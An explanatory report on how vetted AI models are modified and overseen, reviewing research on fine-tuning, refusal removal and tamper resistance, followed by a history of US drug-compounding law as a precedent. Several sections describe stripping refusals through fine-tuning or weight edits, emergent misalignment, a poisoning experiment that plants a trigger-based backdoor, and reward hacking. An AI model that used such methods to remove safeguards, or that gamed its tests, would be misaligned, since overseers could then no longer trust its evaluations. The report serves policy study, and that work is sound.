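# Overseeing Modified Versions of Vetted AI Models

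## What counts as a modified version of a vetted model

Developers of the most capable AI models generally test them for dangerous abilities and bad behavior before release, and governments and independent evaluators sometimes do too. A *vetted model* is one whose risks any of these parties has assessed before or at release. The assessment applies to a specific set of weights and safeguards. The *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns input into output. The *safeguards* are measures meant to stop harmful use or behavior, such as trained refusals or a filter that screens requests. If someone else changes the weights or safeguards, the result is a *modified version*, or derivative, which the original assessment did not cover. For example, a hospital might train the model further on clinical notes, a hobbyist might shrink it to fit on a laptop, or someone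 might train out its refusals.

The organization that trained the vetted model is the *original developer*, and whoever changes it is a *modifier*. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) call them upstream and downstream developers. They note that modifiers do much useful work because original developers lack the capacity and specialist knowledge to adapt a model to every trade. Modifiers can also raise risk, even by accident, by making the model more capable or weakening its safeguards. It is unclear how often this has hurt anyone. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because harm is hard to trace to a particular modification.

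### Changes to the weights

The most common way to adapt a model's behavior is *fine-tuning*, which is further training on new data, usually with far less computation than the original training took. As in the original training, the model makes predictions on examples, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Afterwards most of the weights differ slightly from the originals, so the changes are spread throughout the file. Williams and colleagues cite 2023 work by Davidson and others in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

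A cheaper variant leaves the original weights alone and trains a small *add-on weight set*, or adapter, whose effect adds to theirs. In the best-known form, low-rank adaptation, a layer's weight matrix W stays frozen and the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B sixteen columns wide and A sixteen rows deep, the pair holds 131,072, under 1% as many. So an adapter can circulate as a small file that does nothing by itself, and the person who publishes it need never distribute the vetted model at all. (The modified version, strictly, is the combination. An overseer looking at a website may find only the adapter.)

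*Merging* arithmetically combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, usually fine-tuned versions of one ancestor, without any training. In the simplest case, each new weight is a weighted average of two models' weights, αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂, with α between 0 and 1. A merged model therefore has more than one parent, and it would still need its own testing even if an evaluator had tested all of its parents.

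*Compression* reduces the computing resources needed to run a model. The usual method is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the file to roughly a quarter of its size. Another method, pruning, deletes weights that seem to matter little. The safeguards need to be tested after quantization because rounding changes nearly every weight. This is true even though compression looks like the most innocent change on this list, since the modifier wants the behavior to stay the same.

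*Distillation* is hard to classify. A modifier trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher's weights don't change, and the student may have started from different ones. If a modified version is a model made by changing a vetted model's weights or safeguards, the student is not a modified version of its teacher, though it may well be a modified version of another model. But the student still gains some of the teacher's abilities, and a rule based only on inherited weights will not account for them.

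### Changes around the model

Removing safeguards is a purpose of modification, and it may or may not involve changing the weights. Trained refusals are stored in the weights, so a modifier removes them by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance, or by finding the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights to cancel it. A filter is a separate program, so anyone who runs the model on their own machine can simply leave it out.

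A model can also be modified with *added tools*, such as a web browser, a code interpreter, or access to a company's files. Scaffolding is closely related. It consists of programs that organize a model's reasoning and pass information between several copies of it, for instance so that a chatbot can work as an autonomous agent. Neither requires changing the weights, although some modifiers also fine-tune a model to use its tools better. Williams and colleagues count all of this as modification, and even include prompting techniques that get a model to work through a problem in steps. They have reason to, because most of the enhancements that Davidson and others studied, including fine-tuning and scaffolding, improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Those figures come from much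 weaker models than today's and may not carry over. Still, an evaluator who tests a model without tools is testing a less capable system than the one a customer with tools will use.

The narrower definition, changed weights or changed safeguards, has a real drawback: it leaves out a vetted model that somebody has merely connected to a search engine. But the wider one covers practically every business that builds on an AI model, since nearly all of them write instructions for the model and connect it to some software. "Modifier" would then mean little more than "customer". The narrower definition seems the better place to start, as long as nobody reads it as a finding that tools are harmless.

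### Through the developer's service, or from a download

A modifier can reach a model in two ways, and for oversight the difference matters at least as much as the choice of technique.

Many developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. If the service allows fine-tuning, the customer uploads training examples, the developer trains the new version on its own computers, and the customer uses it remotely. The developer holds the data, can test the new version before switching it on, can monitor how people use it, and can close the account. But the developer may not recognize what the data teaches the model. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which Halawi and others used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and got past both the inspection of the training data and the filters on inputs and outputs.

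An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer can't see what happens to it or take it back. A license can forbid certain changes, but the developer will normally learn of a breach only if the person who modified the model publishes the result.

| Modification | Does it change the weights? | Can an outsider do it through a developer's service? |
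|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Often, on the developer's terms |
| Add-on weight set | Adds to them; the originals stay frozen | Often, on the developer's terms |
| Merging | Yes | No, it takes the files |
| Compression | Yes | No, it takes the files |
| Distillation | Not the teacher's | Yes, by collecting outputs, though terms of use commonly forbid it |
| Removing trained refusals | Yes | Sometimes, by fine-tuning |
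| Removing a filter | No | No, the developer runs it |
| Adding tools or scaffolding | Usually not | Yes |

The download route is worse in some respects, but Williams and colleagues note that a modifier who holds the weights may be better placed to find and fix a problem than one who fine-tunes through a service and never sees inside the model. Fine-tuning through a service leaves control with the developer, and the modifier may not be able to tell what the change did. A modifier who downloads the weights has all the control and insight available, which is fine if the modifier is competent and well-meaning.

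### How many there are

Most public modified versions are on Hugging Face, the largest public repository for sharing AI models. In early 2025, Williams and colleagues put its size at over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified from earlier ones. Later that year, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected data on 1.86 million models for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). That count is now more than a year old and very likely too low.

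Laufer and colleagues also reconstructed family trees, using the tags by which uploaders declare which model they started from. One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 derivatives spread over several generations. IBM's base model has eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tuned versions and thirteen quantized ones. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own. It follows that the other 128 derivatives all descend from IBM's model through one or other of those two. An overseer worried about this family could learn a lot by testing two models first, since whatever went wrong in them had a chance to spread to everything below. (Granite is a modest example, too. Two other trees that Laufer and colleagues drew are considerably larger.)

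The total overstates the amount of oversight needed because it counts models of every kind, including many that nobody has vetted or needs to vet because they are too weak. The most downloaded model in the data, for example, was a detector of explicit images. But the total also leaves out versions that modifiers kept private and those that exist only inside developers' services. The second group could be large. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modification, had over 18,000 client organizations by late 2023, according to Williams and colleagues, though many of them will have changed nothing.

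Laufer and colleagues found that as models are modified, their licenses tend to change from restrictive or commercial to permissive, sometimes departing from the parent model's terms, and their documentation gets shorter. About a third of the models had no model card, the page on which an uploader describes a model's uses and risks.

### What vetting means in December 2026

For most models, vetting still means that the developer tested its own product. Several large companies have written policies for this testing that tie precautions to the dangerous capabilities it reveals, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The United States has added a voluntary government review before release.

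President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies sixty days to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The agencies also had sixty days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

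The government vets models for hacking ability, so a vetted model may have had no official scrutiny for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The threshold is also secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the arrangement for letting the NSA director both set the standard and apply it, with no outside check. Someone who modifies a vetted model also cannot repeat the classified test on the new version to see whether the result still holds.

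The order's text contains nothing on fine-tuned, modified or open-weight models. The framework might, but the government had not published it by early November. A White House official said it was complete by the deadline, as Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed it to companies in early August but didn't let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text and then sued for it, as Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. A first batch of 132 pages arrived in September with nearly everything of substance blacked out, which Marcus (2026) described in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On October 30 the government withheld 30 more records in full. The accompanying index,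 which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through, lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.

What is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people. In Axios's *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, several people briefed on the White House meetings said that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that an explicit clause says nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption, citing three people. The exemption may still change. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies an extension to open-weight models was under consideration.

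None of these accounts mentions a provision on modified versions. If they are accurate, the framework does not cover modified versions of open-weight models, since it covers neither the original models nor anything that happens after release. It is less clear whether it covers a customer's fine-tuned version of a covered closed model. According to Axios, officials asked companies to submit models as close as possible to the form they will release, which suggests that officials would review the original once and not review customers' modified versions.

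### Drug compounding as a precedent

American drug law has long dealt with a similar problem in *compounding*, the making of a drug preparation suited to a patient's needs outside the approval process for manufactured drugs. For example, a pharmacist may turn a tablet into a liquid for a child who can't swallow it, or leave out a dye that a patient is allergic to. Requiring full approval for every such preparation would end the practice, but without any requirements a factory could escape approval by calling itself a pharmacy. Lawmakers therefore had to decide who may customize drugs, for whom, on what scale and under whose inspection. Williams and colleagues include drug alterations among their case studies from other industries, alongside modified aircraft. The comparison is imperfect, since a batch of medicine runs out while a model file can be copied indefinitely. It is still useful because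 the compounding rules have been in force long enough for people to have found ways around them.

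## How much of a safety evaluation survives modification

To decide which modified versions to oversee, an overseer needs to know how far the original's test results still apply to them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that an evaluation of the original is a poor guide to its derivatives, which is roughly right for safeguards but too sweeping for an evaluation as a whole. If testers find that a model can help someone write malware, it is sensible to assume that its modified versions can too, because few modifiers try to remove an ability and the removals tend not to last. A finding that the model refuses to help is less likely to carry over, since a small amount of further training can undo the refusal, even training that has nothing to do with safety. A finding that the model isn't able to help falls in between. It holds until someone adds the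 missing ability, which can cost far less than training the original did.

### Safeguards weakened by accident

In 2023, Qi and others found that fine-tuning models on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened their safety training. Williams and colleagues recount that this happened both to downloadable models and to models that customers fine-tune through a developer's service. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) credits four papers, including Qi's, with showing that as few as 100 harmless examples can do severe damage. A filter for toxic text will not catch such examples because they contain nothing toxic.

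Those were models that researchers had fine-tuned themselves. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (November 2026), Han and Takahashi looked at versions that other people had made and published. From a census of text models on Hugging Face with one to two billion weights, they picked four with many derivatives, about 2,700 in total. A keyword filter cut the number to about 1,300, a language model scored how well each was documented, and the researchers read the best-scoring pages and chose a varied set by hand. For full testing they kept two families, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. The set includes some versions that modifiers had made unsafe on purpose, so it mixes accidental losses of safety with intended ones. It also leaves out badly documented uploads, which could well be less safe.

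They gave each version prompts from 15 public benchmarks and turned the results into four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Two scores reflect how often the model resists harmful requests and requests for help with cyberattacks. A third reflects how often it accepts harmless requests that an overcautious model would refuse, and the fourth covers general knowledge and reasoning.

On harmful requests, Meta's instruction-tuned Llama scored 55.8 and its derivatives averaged 50.9. This 4.9-point drop is a little inflated because the average counts the raw Llama model, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions, as a fine-tuned version. Without it, the drop is about 3.1 points. The Qwen derivatives gained 0.7 points on average. But the versions differ so much that neither average is of much use. The table shows each version's change from its original in points, where a negative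 number means it got worse.

| Version | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyberattack requests | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct* | | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
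| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| *From Qwen3-1.7B* | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| hh_harmful | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Aegis-SFT-DPO and Sushi-Coder became much less safe. APIGen-FC and DynaGuard hardly changed on harmful requests, and Vikhr-Instruct improved. Qwen3-1.7B-FC looks much safer than its original, but it also refuses far more harmless requests, so it may simply refuse more of everything. Its gain also explains why the Qwen average is flat, because the other three Qwen versions lost about 5.2 points on average.

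An overseer could not have told from the descriptions of these versions how much each had lost. Sushi-Coder and code-instruct are both coding models, yet one lost four times as much as the other. Abliterated, whose refusals a modifier had deliberately removed, lost less than code-instruct. Looking inside the models did not help either, since Sushi-Coder's internal pattern for refusal stayed almost identical to the original's while its behavior got worse.

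Han and Takahashi repeated the test on four derivatives of each of two larger models. The derivatives of the Llama model, which has eight billion weights, did slightly better than the original on harmful requests (66.0 against 64.6) but clearly worse on cyberattack requests (66.6 against 74.9). The derivatives of the Qwen model, which has 27 billion, did slightly worse than the original on harmful requests (52.7 against 55.0) and were level with it on cyberattack requests.

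Differences of two or three points here are probably noise. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. No humans labeled a sample to check their judgments. The original Llama also did badly, so its derivatives had limited room to get worse. The losses of 13 points and more are harder to explain as noise.

The same researchers tried to repair the modified versions with a small set of add-on weights. They computed the set once from each original model and attached it, without further training, to every version in that model's family. This raised the Llama versions' average score on harmful requests by 8.5 points, to above the original's. But three of the versions got worse overall, so anyone who used such a patch would still have to test the result.

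Training a small model to reason at length may be a riskier change than most. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two reasoning models with 1.5 billion weights each gave unsafe answers to 54% to 58% of the prompts on two benchmarks. Small models without reasoning training did so on 6% to 22%, and large commercial models on 2.5% to 5.5%. These are mostly different models, so showing that reasoning training caused the difference would require comparing the same model before and after that training.

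### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior well beyond that task, so a tester who checks a model fine-tuned for coding only on coding may miss important changes. *Second Key Update*, an update to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), describes the best-known demonstration. Betley and others (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice in answer to questions on entirely different topics. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases like this, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

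A harmless experiment, also by Betley and others, makes the effect easier to understand. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 American names from an 1838 book that nobody uses any more. The model then took on the manner of a 19th-century person when asked about other things. The most natural explanation is that training made the model more like the sort of writer who would give those answers, and such a writer has plenty of other old-fashioned habits. Somebody who knowingly writes insecure code presumably has other bad habits as well. (The bird effect was much weaker in open-weight models.)

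Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that data can seem harmless when tested alone and still change a model when mixed with clean data. In their simplest experiment, they told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture had a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. It answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

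It seems backwards that clean data should strengthen the effect. Clarke and colleagues explain it with a regression model, which in simplified form is

tendency to answer in German = a × (number task) + b × (Michael),

where each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. In the first dataset both features are always present, so the data fix only the sum a + b, and training puts most of it on a, the task. An ordinary question about Michael doesn't involve the number task, so no German appears. The clean lists contain the task without the tendency. They push a toward zero, and b has to account for everything.

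The same thing happened with bad behavior. The researchers used examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model games the stated test of success instead of doing the job. Each example came with an instruction that asked for reward hacking. Training on these examples alone left the model's rate of misaligned answers to general questions at 6.7%, about where it started. When the researchers replaced four-fifths of the examples with clean ones, keeping the total at 970, the rate rose to 15.7% under the instruction that asked for reward hacking and didn't change under an ordinary one.

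An overseer who inspected only the modifier's dataset, or who tested the finished model only with ordinary prompts, would have missed this. However, the models were small, and the researchers planted the triggers themselves. The effect also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and at a rate of 15.7%, most answers were still unobjectionable. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with any rule that clears a modification because its training data passed a screen.

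### Safeguards removed on purpose

Someone who tries to remove refusals from an open-weight model can expect to succeed. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, none larger than eight billion weights, to nine kinds of tampering. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for specific and convincing help. They counted only results in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies but has lost much of its ability isn't much of a threat. All 21 models reached a score above 0.74, including five that researchers had hardened against such changes.

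Larger models don't seem to fare better. In preliminary tests, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-weight Llama model reached 0.93. Toh and Jain cite earlier work in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing.

Hossain and colleagues included harmless fine-tuning among the nine, which allows a rough comparison between accidental and deliberate damage. For an ordinary Llama model with eight billion weights, the score averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious kinds. Since they searched for the training settings that did the most damage, 0.35 is closer to a worst case than to what a typical hospital or hobbyist would get.

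The hardened models did little better than the rest. The clearest benefit came from a method called TAR, which lowered the worst score by 0.12. But TAR had also cut the model's knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack, and few people would choose to use such a model. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven hardening methods to three models themselves, and none of the methods withstood a full-strength attack. Against a much weaker attack, one method lowered the score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Hardening may therefore be useful against carelessness or against people who give up easily.

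Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that defenses against harmful fine-tuning consistently hold up less well in outside tests than their inventors report. Inventors often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but when outsiders test the same kinds of defense, the best withstand several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so Casper and colleagues doubt that this kind of resistance can ever be a serious barrier. They think developers can at most hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome.

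Few developers of open-weight models have publicly reported how their models respond to such modification. In a survey first released in 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harm. Other developers may have done so since. Nearly all the research concerns fine-tuning. Compression, merging and distillation can also damage safeguards, but researchers have not yet tested hardened models against them in the same adversarial way.

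A report that an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests describes the unmodified model. If the model would be too dangerous without those refusals, its developer has to assume that someone will remove them soon after release.

### Capabilities that grow

Modifiers also make models more capable. In 2023, Davidson and others measured how much capability a cheap modification can add, using the *compute-equivalent gain*. Let S(C) be the benchmark score that a model normally reaches when trained with an amount of computation C. If a modification raises that model's score to S(C′), the gain is C′/C, the factor by which the developer would have had to increase the training computation to get the same improvement.

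The fivefold and twentyfold figures mentioned earlier are gains of this kind. If a developer trained a model with 10^24 arithmetic operations and a modifier's fine-tuning brings a gain of 20, the new version scores on that benchmark like a model trained with 2 × 10^25. If the fine-tuning used 1% of the original computation, it would have taken 10^22 operations, and anyone who looked only at that figure would have thought the change trivial.

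However, a gain of 20 on one benchmark doesn't carry over to every task, and not all the large gains came from fine-tuning. Some came from giving the model tools, or from having it produce several solutions and choose among them. Casper and colleagues cite a newer example from 2025, in which a little fine-tuning combined with more reasoning time took a model well past its advertised abilities. They consider such hidden capacity in open-weight models poorly understood.

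In Han and Takahashi's audit of published versions, by contrast, every fine-tuned small model scored lower than its original on general knowledge and reasoning, by more than nine points on average in both families. The derivatives of the two larger models averaged 13.4 and 8.5 points lower. (The smallest Llama originally scored only 16.9 out of 100, so its results on this measure are not very informative.) Fine-tuning a model for a particular job evidently tends to make it worse at other things. These findings are compatible with Davidson's, which came from techniques that researchers chose because they improve performance. But they mean a modified version isn't more dangerous by default. A model's general score can still fall while a specialist score rises, so an overseer worried about biological weapons should test biology.

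How long a finding of inability lasts depends on how far the model fell short of being useful to an attacker. Most modifications won't close a large gap, but the first competent modifier may close a small one. Williams and colleagues therefore expect unacceptable risk to come more likely from changes to highly capable models, though they acknowledge that someone could greatly improve a weaker one. A developer's result applies to many more modified versions if it includes how close the model came and how it performed after fine-tuning for the dangerous task, rather than only that it passed.

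### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Because refusals are so easy to remove, a developer might prefer that the model never learn the dangerous material. *Unlearning*, which tries to remove knowledge after training, has a poor record. Bengio and colleagues cite research that reversed it by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering the material out of the data before the original training is more promising. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. It cites work by O'Brien and others in which undoing the filter took up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science. According to Casper and colleagues, it does little to stop simpler behavior such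 as abusive language.

In October 2026, outside researchers reported a problem with this result, the best anyone had. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested two of O'Brien's models on hazardous biology questions, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model relearned more slowly, as expected. After the same amount of training, it answered 58.5% of its training questions correctly, against 68.9% for the unfiltered model. But many different sets of weights produce exactly the same answers, and the speed of relearning depends on which set a model has. With an equivalent set of weights, the filtered model reached 69.3%. With another equivalent set, the unfiltered model became the slower of the two, although it had been trained on all the dangerous data.

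Rosati and colleagues' results only partly support the conclusion in their introduction that the resistance was simply an artifact. On questions kept out of the training, the filtered model's score rose from 45.3% to at most 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. They ran each test only three times, with one fairly short training budget, and say that the conclusion concerns those runs. They also prove a more general mathematical result, that a measure of how much information remains in a model at release cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. They construct an artificial case in which no information remains and a single training step restores the behavior. A certificate that the data was removed would therefore not be enough to show that the model will relearn the behavior slowly.

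*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) tests a method that adds an extra training step to data filtering. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to about one billion weights on text with most of the medical documents removed. Once every 50 training steps, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text they had to train each model on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest model needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after the new method, about 20 times as many. The advantage grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model, and general performance suffered little.

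The twentyfold increase starts from a very small number, so the total is still small. At roughly 20 training tokens per weight, the largest model had seen some 20 billion tokens, and an attacker needed only about 0.01% as many to undo the protection by this measure. On medical exam questions the protection lasted longer, and the model still lagged behind the filtered one at the end of a longer attack. The figure for filtering here is far below the 305 million tokens in O'Brien's work, but the subjects, model sizes and definitions of recovery all differ. Glarou and Jaggi ran the attacks themselves, and given the record of other defenses, an overseer should wait for outsiders to try to break this one before relying on it.

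A modifier can also make up for a model's missing knowledge without training it. Casper and colleagues report that O'Brien and others gave a filtered model a text containing the answers to questions about biological threats, and the model answered them well. Connecting such a model to a search engine may restore much of what the developer left out. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test comparing how well a large model without the background knowledge and an expert one find and use such material on complicated tasks.

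### From test scores to harm

These experiments are good evidence that safeguards are easy to remove, but much weaker evidence about how much damage follows. Most of them measure whether a model answers a harmful request, not whether anyone is hurt as a result. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the condition that a tampered model keep its abilities, some models appeared extremely harmful but had lost nearly all their knowledge. One Qwen model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Most of the models in these studies are also small, with between one and eight billion weights, and could give a criminal only limited help even when they comply.

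The clearest case of actual harm involves images. Bengio and colleagues and Casper and colleagues report, citing earlier investigations, that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The modification matters because people have adapted and shared these models specifically for this purpose. This is in some tension with the finding of Williams and colleagues that verifiable cases were scarce, though they accepted that modified versions of the image model Stable Diffusion had made more realistic deepfakes possible.

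There is less evidence of harm from modified language models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they cite a 2025 investigation that identified variants made for malicious tasks. This evidence shows that people are supplying such models, but it doesn't identify anyone harmed by one. Victims are hard to identify partly because journalists covering AI misuse, as Williams and colleagues note, seldom report which model was used or whether someone had modified it. A fraud or cyberattack involving a modified model could appear in the public record simply as a crime committed with AI.

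## How United States law came to separate compounding from drug manufacturing

For a long time, compounding was an ordinary part of American pharmacists' work, and the states regulated it along with the rest of pharmacy. *Federal Authority to Regulate the Compounding of Human Drugs* (Nolan, 2013), a report for Congress, describes how small a role federal law played. The first major federal drug law, from 1906, mostly concerned false labels. It put few limits on pharmacists who labeled their medicines truthfully, and it did not require anyone to show that a medicine was safe before selling it.

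Congress changed this after a disaster with a modified version of a familiar drug. The Department of Justice later described the disaster in its Supreme Court brief in *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center*. A company that had been selling sulfanilamide as capsules and tablets brought out a liquid form in 1937 without adequately testing the solvent, and 107 people died, most of them children.

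The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 barred companies from selling a "new drug" across state lines until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it. At first, a company had to show only that the drug was safe, and approval came automatically after 180 days if the FDA did nothing. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that the drug works, and ended automatic approval.

Read literally, the Act required approval for compounded drugs. It defines a new drug as one that experts don't generally recognize as safe and effective. The Department of Justice explained that each approval covers one product from one maker. A drug that differs materially from an approved one is new, and so is an identical drug from a different company. Under this reading, a pharmacist who left out a dye for an allergic patient was making an unapproved new drug.

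Nobody wanted to enforce the drug approval requirement against ordinary compounding, since a pharmacist can't run clinical trials for a medicine that one patient will take. For about half a century the FDA left compounding to the states, apart from a few court cases in the late 1970s against pharmacies that it thought were really manufacturers. The FDA's position was that ordinary compounding was illegal but that the agency chose not to act against it. Pharmacists replied that compounding was widespread when the law passed in 1938, and that Congress would hardly have outlawed it without mentioning it. Nolan found that even by 2013 the courts had not fully settled whether ordinary compounding was illegal, though they agreed that the FDA could act against manufacturing disguised as compounding.

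The 1962 law also required drug makers to register with the FDA and open their records to inspectors, but it exempted pharmacies that compounded only in the regular course of retail business. As a result, the FDA didn't know who most compounders were and had trouble finding out how much they produced.

### The 1992 policy and section 503A

By the early 1990s, some businesses with pharmacy licenses were producing drugs in quantities that had little relation to individual patients' needs. FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg described this period in her testimony to Congress, *A Continuing Investigation into the Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2013). In March 1992, after reports of patients harmed by compounded drugs, the FDA published a guide to when it would treat a pharmacy as a manufacturer. The warning signs included soliciting business for particular drugs, copying drugs already on the market,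 making drugs before receiving a prescription, and shipping out of state.

Agency staff use a guide of this kind to decide how to exercise their discretion, and it doesn't bind the industry. The industry objected to it anyway and found a good deal of support in Congress. A 1994 bill to protect compounding had one co-sponsor in the House of Representatives. A 1995 bill with the same title had 141, and a broader drug bill in 1996 had 205.

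In 1997 Congress wrote much of the FDA's policy into law as section 503A. A compounded drug that meets the section's conditions is exempt from approval, from the federal manufacturing standards known as current good manufacturing practice, and from the requirement to carry adequate directions for use. The main conditions in the 1997 version were these:

- A licensed pharmacist or physician makes the drug on a valid prescription for an identified patient. They may make limited quantities in advance if they have a history of such prescriptions from an established relationship.
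- The ingredients meet quality standards, and the drug is not one that the FDA has listed as too difficult to compound or as withdrawn from the market because it was unsafe or ineffective.
- The pharmacy doesn't make what are "essentially copies" of commercially available drugs, either regularly or in inordinate amounts.
- No more than 5% of the pharmacy's prescription orders go out of state, unless its state has an agreement with the FDA about such shipments.
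- The pharmacy doesn't solicit prescriptions for a particular drug or type of drug, or advertise one. It may advertise that it does compounding.

The prescription was the obvious test of whether a drug was customized, because it ties the drug to a patient whose doctor has decided that the off-the-shelf product won't do. The limits on copying and out-of-state sales were meant to keep the exemption small. According to the Department of Justice, mass production would expose many people to an untested drug. It would also undermine the approval system, since a firm that skipped the trials could undersell competitors that had paid for them. The justification for exempting compounders had been that their market was too small to cover the cost of testing, which becomes less true as the market grows.

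But these were rough measures of size. The 5% limit was a share of a pharmacy's orders, so a larger pharmacy could ship more. The section set no ceiling on sales within the state. Congress left the government to define "inordinate amounts" for copies, but by 2013 the government still had not issued a regulation defining the term.

### The advertising case and the divided courts

Seven pharmacies sued in November 1998, shortly before the advertising limits took effect, arguing that the limits violated their freedom of speech. The government replied that advertising a particular drug is typical of a manufacturer and unnecessary for a pharmacist who responds to prescriptions. It called such advertising "a fair proxy for actual or intended large-scale manufacturing", as quoted in the veterinary magazine dvm360. The argument has some merit, because a firm that advertises one cream to thousands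 of doctors probably isn't making it in response to each patient's needs.

But the government may restrict truthful advertising of a lawful product only if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The Supreme Court struck down the advertising limits on April 29, 2002, in *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center*. The vote was 5–4, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The majority accepted that the government needed to separate compounding from manufacturing, but thought it could do so in several ways that didn't involve speech.

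That left the rest of section 503A in doubt. Before the case reached the Supreme Court, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, had struck down the entire section. It reasoned that Congress had offered the exemption only in return for the advertising limits, so the exemption could not survive without them. The government had asked for this all-or-nothing reading, and then lost on the advertising limits. Neither side raised the question in the Supreme Court, which didn't rule on it.

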